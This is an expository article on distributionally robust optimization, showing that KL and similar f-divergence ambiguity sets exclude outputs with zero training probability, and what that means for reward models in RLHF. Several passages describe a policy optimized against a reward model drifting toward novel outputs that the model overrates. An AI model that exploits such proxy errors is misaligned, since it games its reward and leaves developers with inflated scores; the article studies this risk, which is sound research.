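# Support mismatch: why f-divergence ambiguity sets exclude the outputs optimizers find

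## Robust training and the argument about novel outputs

Distributionally robust optimization is a way to make decisions or train models when nobody knows the relevant probabilities exactly. The decision maker specifies a set of probability distributions that might include the true one, then picks the decision with the smallest average loss under the worst distribution in the set. Operations researchers developed the method for problems such as deciding how much stock to order. Machine learning researchers later adopted it, partly because deployed models often receive data unlike their training data.

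One common way to build an ambiguity set is to include every distribution within some distance of a nominal distribution, usually the training sample. The distance is often an f-divergence, which is computed from the ratios between two distributions' probabilities. The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Many sets of this kind exclude every distribution that gives any probability to an outcome absent from the nominal one. That could be a serious gap when an optimizer searches for high-scoring outputs, because the search may end on outputs that are not in the training sample.

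### How a policy picks the distribution that tests the reward model

People cannot judge every output that a language model produces during training, so developers train a second model to imitate human judgements. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the usual procedure. A language model, called the reference policy, writes two responses to a prompt, and a person marks the better one. A reward model learns from many such pairs to score each response, so that the difference between two scores predicts which response the person will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the average score of its responses. The model being adjusted is called a policy, which means a distribution over outputs.

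Write $\hat r(y)$ for the score of an output $y$, $r(y)$ for its true quality, and $e(y) = \hat r(y) - r(y)$ for the proxy error, the amount by which the score overstates the quality. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(y)].$$

The optimizer raises the left-hand side and cannot separate the two terms on the right, so it favors an output that is overrated by five points exactly as much as one that is five points better.

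Optimizing a policy against a reward model comes close to selecting responses for being hard to score. Distribution shift usually involves no such selection. A classifier trained on scans from one hospital may do badly at another, but the second hospital did not select its patients for being hard to classify. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call the resulting misspecification "decision-dependent" because changing the policy also changes the responses on which the reward model has to extrapolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, uses "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimized policy's outputs.

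More data from the reference policy may not close the gap. Ackermann et al. realistically assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the parameters that fit best on the reference policy's outputs, and these generally fit worse on a later policy's outputs, even with unlimited comparisons.

### Minimizing the worst expected loss

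Ordinary training picks parameters $\theta$ to minimize the expected loss $\mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell(\theta, y)]$ under a single distribution $P$. The robust version replaces $P$ with a set $\mathcal{U}$, the ambiguity set, and solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta, y)].$$

The inner problem finds the largest expected loss over all distributions in the set, which is the robust value. The outer problem chooses the parameters that make it as small as possible. Where the set surrounds a nominal distribution $P$, it has the form

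$$\mathcal{U}_{\rho}(P) = \{\, Q : D(Q, P) \le \rho \,\},$$

with $D$ a measure of difference between distributions and $\rho$ the radius, the largest difference allowed. With the usual choices of $D$, a radius of zero leaves only $P$ and gives back ordinary training.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), a long survey of the field, places the method between two older ones. Stochastic programming assumes that one distribution is correct. Classical robust optimization uses no probabilities and chooses the decision whose worst outcome is least bad. Distributionally robust optimization reduces to classical robust optimization when the ambiguity set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, because the worst of these distributions puts all its probability on the worst outcome.

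Suppose the training sample contains four outputs, A to D, and the optimizer can also produce a fifth, N. The reward model gives N its highest score.

| Output | Nominal probability | Proxy error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| N | 0 | 10 |

If we hold the reward model fixed and treat its proxy error as the loss, only the inner problem remains. Under the nominal distribution, the mean error is $0.03 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.12$. Moving 0.1 of probability from A to D raises the mean error to 0.17. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the nominal one is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.2\ln(0.2/0.1)$, or about 0.052 nats. A KL set with radius 0.06 contains this distribution, so the robust value for that set is at least 0.17.

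Two definitions settle where N stands. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability, so here $\operatorname{supp}(P) = \{A, B, C, D\}$. (For continuous outputs, where single points usually have probability zero, it is the smallest closed set that holds all the probability.) A distribution $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, written $Q \ll P$, if every event with probability zero under $P$ also has probability zero under $Q$:

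$$P(E) = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ Q(E) = 0 \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

For a finite or countable list of outputs, $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ when $\operatorname{supp}(Q) \subseteq \operatorname{supp}(P)$. The relation is not symmetric. A policy that always produces D is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, but $P$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to that policy. A novel output is one with zero probability under the nominal distribution. N is novel, so a policy that produces it even one time in a million fails the condition.

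When outputs are continuous, absolute continuity requires more than one support lying inside the other. For example, the support of a point mass at 0.5 lies inside that of the uniform distribution on [0, 1], but the point mass is not absolutely continuous with respect to the uniform distribution, because the uniform distribution gives 0.5 probability zero.

### Ambiguity sets from Scarf to Ben-Tal

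The first ambiguity sets were not limited to observed outcomes. In 1958 the economist Herbert Scarf studied a newsvendor who must order papers before knowing the day's demand and cannot resell the leftovers. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand. The ambiguity set contains every distribution on the non-negative numbers with that mean and variance, and the seller orders the quantity with the highest worst-case profit.

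Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, give the solution in closed form. For demand with a mean of 50 and a variance of 50, and a newspaper that costs the seller a tenth of its selling price, their formulas put the best order at about 59.4 papers. The worst demand distribution for that order has two values, about 47.6 with probability 0.9 and about 71.2 with probability 0.1. Neither value has to appear in the seller's records, and both would change if the order changed.

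Later work still used moments but relaxed the assumption that the decision maker knows them. In 2010, for instance, Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed a set that allows for errors in the estimated mean and covariance. Critics instead objected that fixing a few moments admits too many distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) call it a "curious assumption" that someone should know certain moments exactly and nothing else about a distribution. Kuhn and his co-authors similarly argue that such sets always include implausible distributions that ample data would rule out.

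Sets built around the data itself were the response. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, which appeared as a journal article in 2013, gave the approach its general form. Others had already used particular divergences, such as chi-squared in inventory control and KL in portfolio selection. Ben-Tal's group treated f-divergences as a class. They showed that most of the familiar ones lead to problems that computers can solve efficiently, and they gave the radius a statistical meaning. With $n$ independent observations sorted into $m$ categories, the set of distributions within

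$$\rho = \frac{f''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha}$$

of the observed frequencies is an approximate confidence region at level $1-\alpha$. Here $f$ is the convex function that defines the divergence, and $\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha}$ is a percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom.

For KL divergence, $f''(1) = 1$. If the example's frequencies come from 50 sampled outputs in four categories, the 95% radius is $7.81/100$, or about 0.078, and the set includes the distribution that moved a tenth of the probability from A to D. With 100 samples, the radius falls to 0.039 and the set excludes it.

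That is sensible for the problem Ben-Tal's group was addressing, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of its source, so the set of plausible sources should shrink. But the confidence level concerns the distribution that generated the sample. The policy that an optimizer later produces using the reward model's scores is a different distribution, and a 95% region for the sample's source implies nothing about how likely the policy is to fall inside it. A developer can choose a larger radius for that reason. The support argument addresses whether a larger radius would help with N.

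### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. A robust guarantee bounds the expected error under every distribution in the ambiguity set.
2. The guarantee covers a policy only if the policy's output distribution is in the set.
3. Ambiguity sets built from f-divergences contain only distributions that are absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal one.
4. Optimized policies put positive probability on novel outputs.

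The guarantee therefore does not cover optimized policies. The bound holds only for distributions inside the ambiguity set, and a policy that can produce a novel output lies outside that set because its distribution is not absolutely continuous with respect to the nominal one.

The first two premises follow from the definition of the robust value as a supremum over the set. Authors often state the claim about absolute continuity more broadly than it holds. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) attributes the property to f-divergence sets in general. So does *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022), which calls the lack of this restriction the crucial advantage of Wasserstein sets, where distance depends on how much probability must move between outputs and how far. Gao and Kleywegt claim the property only for some f-divergences,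 including KL.

For KL the claim is a theorem, because the divergence is infinite whenever $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that $P$ rules out. Some other f-divergences stay finite there. Kuhn and colleagues point out that, even for these, much of the literature works with a restricted set that imposes $Q \ll P$ as a separate condition, a practice they trace to Ben-Tal's group. The restricted set then excludes novel outputs because the modeller chose to add that condition, not because the divergence requires it.

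The premise about optimized policies is empirical, and whether it holds depends on what is at the centre of the set. If the centre is a finite training sample, every output outside the sample has nominal probability zero, so almost any long response from a policy will be novel in this sense, including harmless ones. If the centre is instead the language model that generated the sample, then strictly speaking no output is novel, because a language model with the standard softmax output layer gives every possible completion some positive probability, as Ackermann and colleagues note.

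In the example, when the KL set is centred on the sample, a policy's error can far exceed the robust value. The worst distribution supported on A to D always produces D and has an error of 0.5, so no KL set around the nominal distribution can have a robust value above 0.5, whatever its radius. A policy that produces N 5% of the time and otherwise follows the nominal probabilities has a mean error of $0.95 \times 0.12 + 0.05 \times 10 = 0.614$. Maximizing the score without restraint leads to a policy that always produces N, which has an error of 10.

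The robust value depends only on the errors of A to D, so it carries no information about the error of N. If N's error were zero instead of 10, the policy that always produces N would be perfectly safe, but the KL ambiguity set, its worst distribution and its robust value would not change. They would also be the same if the error were 1,000. The figure of 10 is an assumption of the example, and the argument does not show that reward models are badly wrong about novel outputs. A real reward model may extrapolate well to text it has never seen, since people train such models to generalize beyond the sample.

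Nor does the guarantee become worthless for a policy that produces N occasionally. Suppose the policy draws from some distribution $Q$ in the ambiguity set with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and produces N with probability $\varepsilon$. If $V$ is the robust value, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e(y)] \le (1-\varepsilon)\,V + \varepsilon\, e(N).$$

Robust optimization supplies $V$, but a bound on $e(N)$ has to come from another source, such as people who check the policy's new outputs or an assumption about how much the proxy error can differ between similar outputs.

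## Why no radius admits a zero-probability output

A KL set with a radius of 0.06 includes a distribution that moves a tenth of the probability from A to D. A larger radius allows bigger moves among A, B, C and D. No finite radius allows a distribution that gives N even a millionth of the probability, because an f-divergence depends on ratios of probabilities and N's ratio has a denominator of zero.

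### The cost of probability outside the nominal support

For a finite list of outputs, the f-divergence of a distribution $Q$ from the nominal distribution $P$ is

$$D_f(Q, P) = \sum_y P(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}\right),$$

where $f$ is convex and $f(1) = 0$. KL divergence uses $f(t) = t \ln t$, and Pearson's chi-squared divergence uses $f(t) = (t-1)^2$. In the distribution that moves a tenth of the probability from A to D, the ratio is 0.75 for A, 2 for D and 1 for the rest.

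For N, the formula calls for zero times $f$ of something divided by zero. To find a sensible value, give N a small nominal probability $\delta$ and then let $\delta$ shrink. If $Q$ produces N with probability $\varepsilon$, and $t = \varepsilon/\delta$, N's term in the sum is

$$\delta\, f\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right) = \varepsilon\,\frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

As $\delta$ goes to zero, $t$ goes to infinity and the term approaches $\varepsilon f'_\infty$, where

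$$f'_\infty = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{f(t)}{t}.$$

*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Moreau Envelopes of f-Divergences* (2024) calls this limit the recession constant. The limit always exists, though it may be infinite, because the slope of a convex function never decreases. The standard definition of an f-divergence uses the limit for the missing term, so placing probability on a novel output adds that probability times the recession constant to the divergence.

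The same split works for continuous outputs. Any $Q$ divides in exactly one way into a part $Q_c$ that has a density ratio with respect to $P$ and a part $Q_s$ that lies entirely on an event with nominal probability zero. With $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of all outputs, the general formula, as *Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* (2021) gives it for a broader class of measures, becomes

$$D_f(Q, P) = \int f\!\left(\frac{dQ_c}{dP}\right) dP \;+\; f'_\infty\, Q_s(\mathcal{Y}).$$

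If a policy produces N with probability 0.05 and otherwise follows the nominal probabilities, then $Q_s(\mathcal{Y}) = 0.05$. The divergence depends only on the total probability of novel outputs, so a harmless paraphrase of a training response adds as much to it as an equally probable page of gibberish.

For KL divergence, $f(t)/t = \ln t$. For Pearson's chi-squared, $f(t)/t = t - 2 + 1/t$. Both grow without limit, so both recession constants are infinite, and the exclusion of novel outputs follows in three steps:

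1. Suppose $Q$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $P$. Then some event $E$ has $P(E) = 0$ and $Q(E) > 0$.
2. The part $Q_c$ gives $E$ no probability, so $Q_s(E) = Q(E) > 0$ and the second term of the formula is infinite.
3. The first term cannot cancel it. A convex $f$ with $f(1) = 0$ lies on or above some line $s(t-1)$, so the integral is at least $-s\,Q_s(\mathcal{Y})$, which is finite.

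Hence $D_f(Q, P) = \infty$, which exceeds every finite radius. An infinite radius would admit $Q$, but also every other distribution, and the problem would become classical robust optimization over all possible outputs.

The proof shows that absolute continuity, $Q \ll P$, is necessary for membership in a KL set, but it is not always sufficient, even at a very large radius. Kuhn and colleagues write that when the recession constant is infinite, the divergence is finite "if and only if" $Q \ll P$, but the "if" can fail when there are infinitely many outputs. For example, let $P$ give the $k$-th output probability $2^{-k}$, and let $Q$ give it a probability proportional to $1/k^2$. Each distribution gives every output positive probability, yet the KL divergence of $Q$ from $P$ is infinite because $Q$'s tail is so much heavier.

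In this literature, the same name can refer to different divergences. Pearson's chi-squared divergence divides the squared differences by the nominal probabilities. Ben-Tal and colleagues call this the "modified" chi-squared distance and use "chi-squared distance" for a version that divides by the other distribution's probabilities and has a finite recession constant. Similarly, some authors use "KL divergence" for the divergence with its arguments reversed. The proof applies when the nominal probability is in the denominator, whatever the divergence is called.

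Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, classify divergences by whether they can "suppress" or "pop" scenarios. A divergence can suppress a scenario if its ambiguity set can contain distributions that give zero probability to an outcome with positive nominal probability. It can pop a scenario if the set can contain distributions that give positive probability to an outcome with zero nominal probability. KL and Pearson's chi-squared can suppress but cannot pop. A large enough KL set around the example's sample therefore contains a policy that never produces A, but no KL set around it contains a policy that sometimes produces N.

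### The dual formula for KL

A second route to the same conclusion starts from the robust value itself. For a KL set, the search over distributions reduces to a search over a single positive number $\lambda$. Assume that the loss $\ell$ is bounded, and for each $\lambda > 0$ define a reweighted version of the nominal distribution,

$$P_\lambda(y) = \frac{P(y)\, e^{\ell(y)/\lambda}}{Z_\lambda}, \qquad Z_\lambda = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right].$$

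This "tilted" distribution favors outputs with high losses, and it favors them more strongly when $\lambda$ is small. For any $Q \ll P$ with finite KL divergence from $P$, substituting the definition of $P_\lambda$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q, P_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(Q, P) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \ln Z_\lambda.$$

A KL divergence is never negative. Rearranging, and using $\mathrm{KL}(Q, P) \le \rho$ for every $Q$ in the set, we get

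$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \;\le\; \lambda\rho + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right].$$

This bound holds for every distribution in the set and every positive $\lambda$, so the smallest value of the right-hand side is an upper bound on the robust value. If some $\lambda$ puts $P_\lambda$ at a distance of exactly $\rho$ from $P$, then choosing $Q = P_\lambda$ turns both inequalities into equalities and the bound is exact. It also turns out to be exact at larger radii, where the best $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. The robust value is therefore

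$$V(\rho) = \inf_{\lambda > 0}\left\{ \lambda\rho + \lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right] \right\}.$$

The formula is useful because it replaces a maximization nested inside a minimization with one minimization. Hu and Hong (2013) reduce the whole robust problem to a convex minimization this way in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

In the example, the expectation inside the logarithm is

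$$0.4 + 0.3\,e^{0.1/\lambda} + 0.2\,e^{0.2/\lambda} + 0.1\,e^{0.5/\lambda} + 0 \cdot e^{10/\lambda}.$$

The last term multiplies $e^{10/\lambda}$ by N's nominal probability, which is zero, so the term is zero for every positive $\lambda$. N's error therefore has no effect at any radius, even though the exponential greatly magnifies large losses, especially when $\lambda$ is small.

*Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) reaches this conclusion for the entropic value-at-risk, a financial risk measure that, at level $\alpha$, equals the KL robust value with radius $-\ln\alpha$. At every level, the measure does not depend on the loss in any state with zero nominal probability, which the paper calls its "blind spot".

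### Where the robust value stops rising

The following values come from solving the dual formula for the example at several radii. The last column is the probability that the worst distribution in the set assigns to D, the sampled output with the largest error.

| KL radius (nats) | Robust value | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.175 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.376 | 0.67 |
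| 2 | 0.481 | 0.95 |
| 2.303 or more | 0.5 | 1 |

The robust value reaches its maximum of 0.5 once the set contains the policy that always produces D. That policy's KL divergence from the nominal distribution is $\ln(1/0.1)$, or about 2.303 nats. Since D is the least probable output in the sample, a set large enough to contain this policy also contains every other distribution on A to D. Raising the radius from 2.303 to 100 adds nothing to the set, because the remaining distributions all assign positive probability to N and therefore have infinite divergence.

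With chi-squared divergence, the same policy lies at a distance of $1/0.1 - 1 = 9$, and the robust value again stops rising at 0.5. A KL tilt multiplies each nominal probability by a positive number, so all four outputs have positive probability until the radius reaches 2.303. The worst chi-squared distribution instead assigns zero probability to outputs one at a time as the radius grows, starting with the smallest error: A at radius 1.5, where the robust value is 0.3, B at radius 4, where it is 0.4, and C at radius 9.

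Love and Bayraksan found both patterns in a small planning problem for electricity generation with six scenarios, each observed once. They set the radius with the 95% confidence formula from Ben-Tal's group. The worst chi-squared distribution at that radius gave three scenarios zero probability and the costliest 0.64. The worst KL distribution gave all six positive probability, with 0.72 on the costliest. At larger radii, the costliest scenario took all the probability in both cases, which for six equally weighted scenarios happens at $\ln 6$ (about 1.79 nats) for KL and at 5 for chi-squared.

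Let $p^*$ be the total probability that the nominal distribution $P$ assigns to the outputs with the largest loss in its support. Among distributions that produce only those outputs, the one closest to $P$ in KL divergence keeps their relative probabilities and multiplies each by $1/p^*$. Its KL divergence from $P$ is $\ln(1/p^*)$, so the robust value reaches the largest loss at exactly that radius. *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) uses the same construction for a related family of risk measures.

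A training sample of $n$ distinct outputs gives each a nominal probability of $1/n$. If a single output has the largest loss, the KL robust value reaches that loss at a radius of $\ln n$ nats and never exceeds it. For 30,000 samples, $\ln n$ is about 10.3, and the corresponding chi-squared radius is 29,999. Raising the KL radius from 10.3 to 20 "to be safe" does not change the guarantee, which is that any policy limited to training outputs will have a mean loss no higher than the worst training loss.

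The stopping point is finite because the largest loss has positive nominal probability. If losses are continuous, the largest loss may have zero nominal probability, and the robust value then keeps rising toward the essential supremum without reaching it. The essential supremum is the largest loss once we ignore events with nominal probability zero. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) says the entropic value-at-risk has "full spectrum coverage" because it ranges from the mean loss to the essential supremum. That range does not extend beyond the nominal support, and the paper itself uses Wasserstein sets for its agents.

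Robust training might still improve the reward model's score for N, because changing the model's parameters to reduce its error on D also changes its scores for other outputs. But two parameter settings with the same errors on A to D have the same robust value at every finite KL radius, so the training objective doesn't favor one that scores N correctly over one that overrates it by 10 points.

### Sets that exclude novel outputs by definition

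For KL and Pearson's chi-squared, the exclusion of N follows from the divergence. The restricted sets that many papers use exclude it for every f-divergence, because their definition includes absolute continuity:

$$\{\, Q : Q \ll P,\; D_f(Q, P) \le \rho \,\}.$$

The condition $Q \ll P$ is redundant when the recession constant is infinite, but when the constant is finite, the condition excludes distributions that are within the radius.

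Kuhn and colleagues' dual formula for a general f-divergence makes the effect of the condition visible. It uses the convex conjugate $f^*(s) = \sup_{t \ge 0}\{st - f(t)\}$ and a second variable $\lambda_0$. Under mild conditions, the robust value over the unrestricted set is the infimum of

$$\lambda_0 + \lambda\rho + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell - \lambda_0}{\lambda}\right)\right]
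\quad \text{subject to} \quad \lambda_0 + \lambda f'_\infty \ge \sup_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \ell(y).$$

The expectation covers only the nominal support, so losses at novel outputs enter the dual only through the constraint, whose supremum is over every possible output. If $f'_\infty$ is infinite, any positive $\lambda$ satisfies the constraint, and those losses do not affect the dual. For KL, with $f(t) = t \ln t$, the conjugate is $f^*(s) = e^{s-1}$, and minimizing over $\lambda_0$ recovers the formula with the logarithm. The dual for a restricted set has the same objective but no constraint, so losses at novel outputs do not affect it for any $f$.

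The restriction matters for total variation, the share of probability that one must move to turn one distribution into another. With a radius of 0.2, the worst distribution in the restricted set is the one with 0.2 of the probability moved from A to D, so the robust value is $0.12 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.22$ regardless of N's error. Without the restriction, the same 0.2 could go to N.

Although Kuhn and colleagues trace restricted sets to Ben-Tal's group, the 2011 version of the group's work does not state $Q \ll P$ as a separate rule, and its definition of the divergence includes the general convention for zero nominal probabilities. But it uses a fixed list of scenarios. If that list contains only outcomes that appear in the data, every distribution on it is absolutely continuous with respect to the observed frequencies, and a novel output is excluded whichever divergence one chooses. In *Robust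 Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025) state the same convention but then assume that every scenario has positive nominal probability, so the convention never applies.

To know whether a published guarantee covers novel outputs, a reader therefore has to check the list of possible outcomes as well as the divergence. Love and Bayraksan suggest adding unobserved scenarios of interest to the list, for instance on expert advice, and using a divergence that can give them positive probability. That requires someone to think of each scenario and estimate its loss, which isn't possible for an output that nobody anticipated before the optimizer found it.

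### What reweighting protects against

Every distribution in a KL set around a sample is a reweighting of that sample. This is useful when the deployed system will meet the same kinds of cases in different proportions. Suppose that 5% of a reward model's training comparisons concern medicine, and that its errors are larger there. If users later ask about medicine half the time, and the mix of questions within each group stays the same, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is

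$$0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} \approx 0.83 \text{ nats}.$$

A KL set with a radius of about 0.83 covers this shift, even if the developer didn't know that medicine was the topic that would grow. The same set covers any other group whose share grows from 5% to half. A radius of $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, covers a shift to medical questions alone.

*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* describes a comparable case in public policy. A state government wants to decide who should join an employment program, but the only trial took place in another state. If the two populations differ only in characteristics such as age and previous earnings, and the government knows the ratio between the distributions of those characteristics, it can reweight the trial's results to estimate outcomes in its own state. Reweighting cannot estimate outcomes for people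 unlike anyone in the trial, or correct for local economic conditions that change how people respond to the program.

Because a KL set around a sample only reweights the observed outcomes, it can exclude even the distribution that generated the data. Gao and Kleywegt point out that when outcomes are real numbers, a KL set around a finite sample contains no continuous distribution. If the sample came from a normal distribution, that distribution lies outside the set at every radius, however large the sample.

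The confidence regions of Ben-Tal's group avoid this problem by sorting outcomes into categories that cover every possibility. Any new outcome falls into one of these categories, and a category that already contains data has positive nominal probability. A developer could sort responses by topic and length in the same way, so that N shares a category with D. The KL set would then include policies that produce N, but the calculation would assign N the category's loss. If that loss came from D alone, it would be 0.5, and the robust value would still not exceed 0.5 even though N's true error was 10. Categories help only if the outputs within each one have similar errors, and an f-divergence can't be used to check this because it doesn't measure similarity between outputs.

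## Divergences that admit some novel probability

The proof for KL and Pearson's chi-squared relied on an infinite recession constant. Several well-known f-divergences have a finite one, so their unrestricted ambiguity sets can include a policy that sometimes produces N. It is therefore false in general that f-divergence sets contain only absolutely continuous distributions, which was the third premise of the support argument. A weaker version of the premise holds for every f-divergence.

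### How much novel probability a radius allows

Total variation, squared Hellinger distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence, Neyman's chi-squared and reversed KL each have a finite constant. Squared Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities. Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture. Neyman's chi-squared and reversed KL are Pearson's chi-squared and KL with their arguments swapped.

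Suppose a policy $Q$ gives novel outputs a total probability of $s$. The outputs in the nominal support share the remaining $1-s$, so the ratio of $Q$'s probability to the nominal probability averages $1-s$ under $P$. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Applied to the general formula for an f-divergence, it gives

$$D_f(Q, P) \;\ge\; f(1-s) + s\, f'_\infty.$$

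*Csiszár indices and interpolating copulas* (2026) uses the same step to prove that f-divergences are never negative. The two sides are equal when $Q$ multiplies every nominal probability by $1-s$, so scaling everything down evenly is always a cheapest way to make room for novel outputs. The right-hand side never decreases as $s$ grows. The largest novel share in a set of radius $\rho$ is therefore the largest $s$ for which

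$$f(1-s) + s\, f'_\infty \le \rho.$$

| Divergence | $f(t)$ | Recession constant | Largest novel share at radius $\rho$ | Share at $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \lvert t-1 \rvert$ | $\tfrac12$ | $\rho$ | 0.100 |
| Squared Hellinger | $(\sqrt t - 1)^2$ | 1 | $\rho - \rho^2/4$ | 0.098 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\left[t \ln t - (1+t)\ln\tfrac{1+t}{2}\right]$ | $\tfrac12 \ln 2$ | no closed form | 0.260 |
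| Neyman chi-squared | $(t-1)^2/t$ | 1 | $\rho/(1+\rho)$ | 0.091 |
| Reversed KL | $t - 1 - \ln t$ | 1 | $1 - e^{-\rho}$ | 0.095 |

The formula for total variation applies up to a radius of 1, and the one for squared Hellinger up to 2. Adding a multiple of $t-1$ to $f$ changes the recession constant but not the divergence between two probability distributions, so the constants are comparable only after fixing a version of each $f$. The table uses the version whose minimum is at $t = 1$. The radii aren't comparable across rows. A radius of 0.1 is a much larger share of the Jensen–Shannon maximum, about 0.69, than of the squared Hellinger maximum, 2.

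The change from admitting novel outputs to excluding them can be gradual. Kuhn and colleagues list the Cressie–Read family, which has a parameter $\beta$ and includes several familiar divergences. It approaches reversed KL as $\beta$ goes to 0, equals twice the squared Hellinger distance at $\beta = 1/2$ and approaches KL as $\beta$ goes to 1. Between 0 and 1, the recession constant is $1/(1-\beta)$, and the inequality above gives a largest novel share of

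$$1 - \bigl(1 - \beta(1-\beta)\rho\bigr)^{1/\beta},$$

or roughly $(1-\beta)\rho$ when the radius is small. At a radius of 0.1, the set allows about 1% novel probability for $\beta = 0.9$, about 0.1% for $\beta = 0.99$, and none in the KL limit.

The novel share has a statistical meaning for reversed KL, whose ambiguity sets Kuhn and colleagues call "likelihood" ambiguity sets. When the possible outcomes are discrete and the centre is a sample of size $n$, the set contains every source under which the sample is at least $e^{-n\rho}$ times as likely as it is under the observed frequencies. A source that produces novel outputs with probability $s$ has probability $(1-s)^n$ of producing none in $n$ samples. Setting this equal to $e^{-n\rho}$ gives the share in the table.

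The admitted novel share shrinks as the sample grows. If we count N as a fifth category, the 95% confidence formula from Ben-Tal's group gives a reversed KL radius of about 0.095 for 50 samples, which allows a novel share of 9%. For 5,000 samples, the share is about 0.1%. These limits apply to the distribution that produced the sample, not to an optimized policy.

### The worst loss anywhere

A total variation set of radius 0.1 around the example's sample contains the distribution that moves 0.1 of the probability from A to N. A has no error and N has an error of 10, so the mean error rises from 0.12 to $0.12 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1.12$, the highest in the set. The highest mean error in a reversed KL set of the same radius is about 1.06.

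So these sets do respond to N's error, unlike KL sets. If the error were 1,000, the total variation value would be 100.12. The trouble is that the calculation needs the error as an input. All novel outputs add equally to an f-divergence, so the worst distribution puts its novel probability on whichever has the largest loss. For total variation, with $L$ for the largest loss over every possible output, the robust value is

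$$V(\rho) = \rho L + (1-\rho)\, M_{1-\rho},$$

where $M_{1-\rho}$ is the mean loss over the worst $1-\rho$ share of the nominal distribution. In the example, the worst 90% leaves out a quarter of A's probability and has a mean error of $0.12/0.9$. The formula then gives $1 + 0.12 = 1.12$, as before.

The sample determines $M_{1-\rho}$ but gives no information about $L$. If the reward model overrated a single possible output by a million points, the robust value would rise above 100,000, even if no optimizer would ever find that output. Knowing that most novel outputs are harmless does not help, because $L$ is a maximum rather than an average.

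Other bounded divergences have the same problem. An inequality in *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) implies that the total variation set of radius $\rho$ lies inside the f-divergence set of radius $\rho\,(f(0) + f'_\infty)$. For squared Hellinger, $f(0) + f'_\infty = 2$. The squared Hellinger set of radius 0.2 therefore contains the total variation set of radius 0.1, and its robust value is at least 1.12.

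A developer who can bound the error does get a guarantee. Suppose the scores and the true qualities both lie between 0 and 1, perhaps because the developer clips the scores and people rate quality on the same scale. Then no output can have an error above 1, and the total variation value for the example's sample is at most $0.12 + 0.1 = 0.22$ at radius 0.1. This bound covers policies that produce novel outputs up to a tenth of the time, with no assumption about which ones. It weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the sample. At radius 0.5 it is 0.61, and at radius 1 it is 1, the same as the maximum error already assumed.

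### Policies that produce only novel outputs

A policy that maximizes the score without restraint produces only novel outputs. The usual premise can be repaired for this case: an f-divergence set excludes every policy that produces only novel outputs, unless the set contains every distribution.

The proof needs an upper bound on the divergence. Because $f$ is convex, the slope $(f(t) - f(0))/t$ never decreases as $t$ grows, and its limit is the recession constant. Hence

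$$f(t) \le f(0) + t\, f'_\infty \quad \text{for every } t \ge 0.$$

Split $Q$ into $Q_c$ and its novel part $Q_s$, as in the general formula. Substituting the ratio for $t$ and averaging over $P$ shows that the first term of the divergence is at most $f(0) + f'_\infty Q_c(\mathcal{Y})$. The second term is $f'_\infty Q_s(\mathcal{Y})$. The two parts of $Q$ add up to 1, so

$$D_f(Q, P) \le f(0) + f'_\infty.$$

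If $Q$ produces only novel outputs, the ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is zero everywhere on the support of $P$. The first term of the divergence is then $f(0)$ and the second is $f'_\infty$, and their sum is the largest value the divergence can take. Any ambiguity set that includes $Q$ must have a radius at least this large, so it also includes every other distribution.

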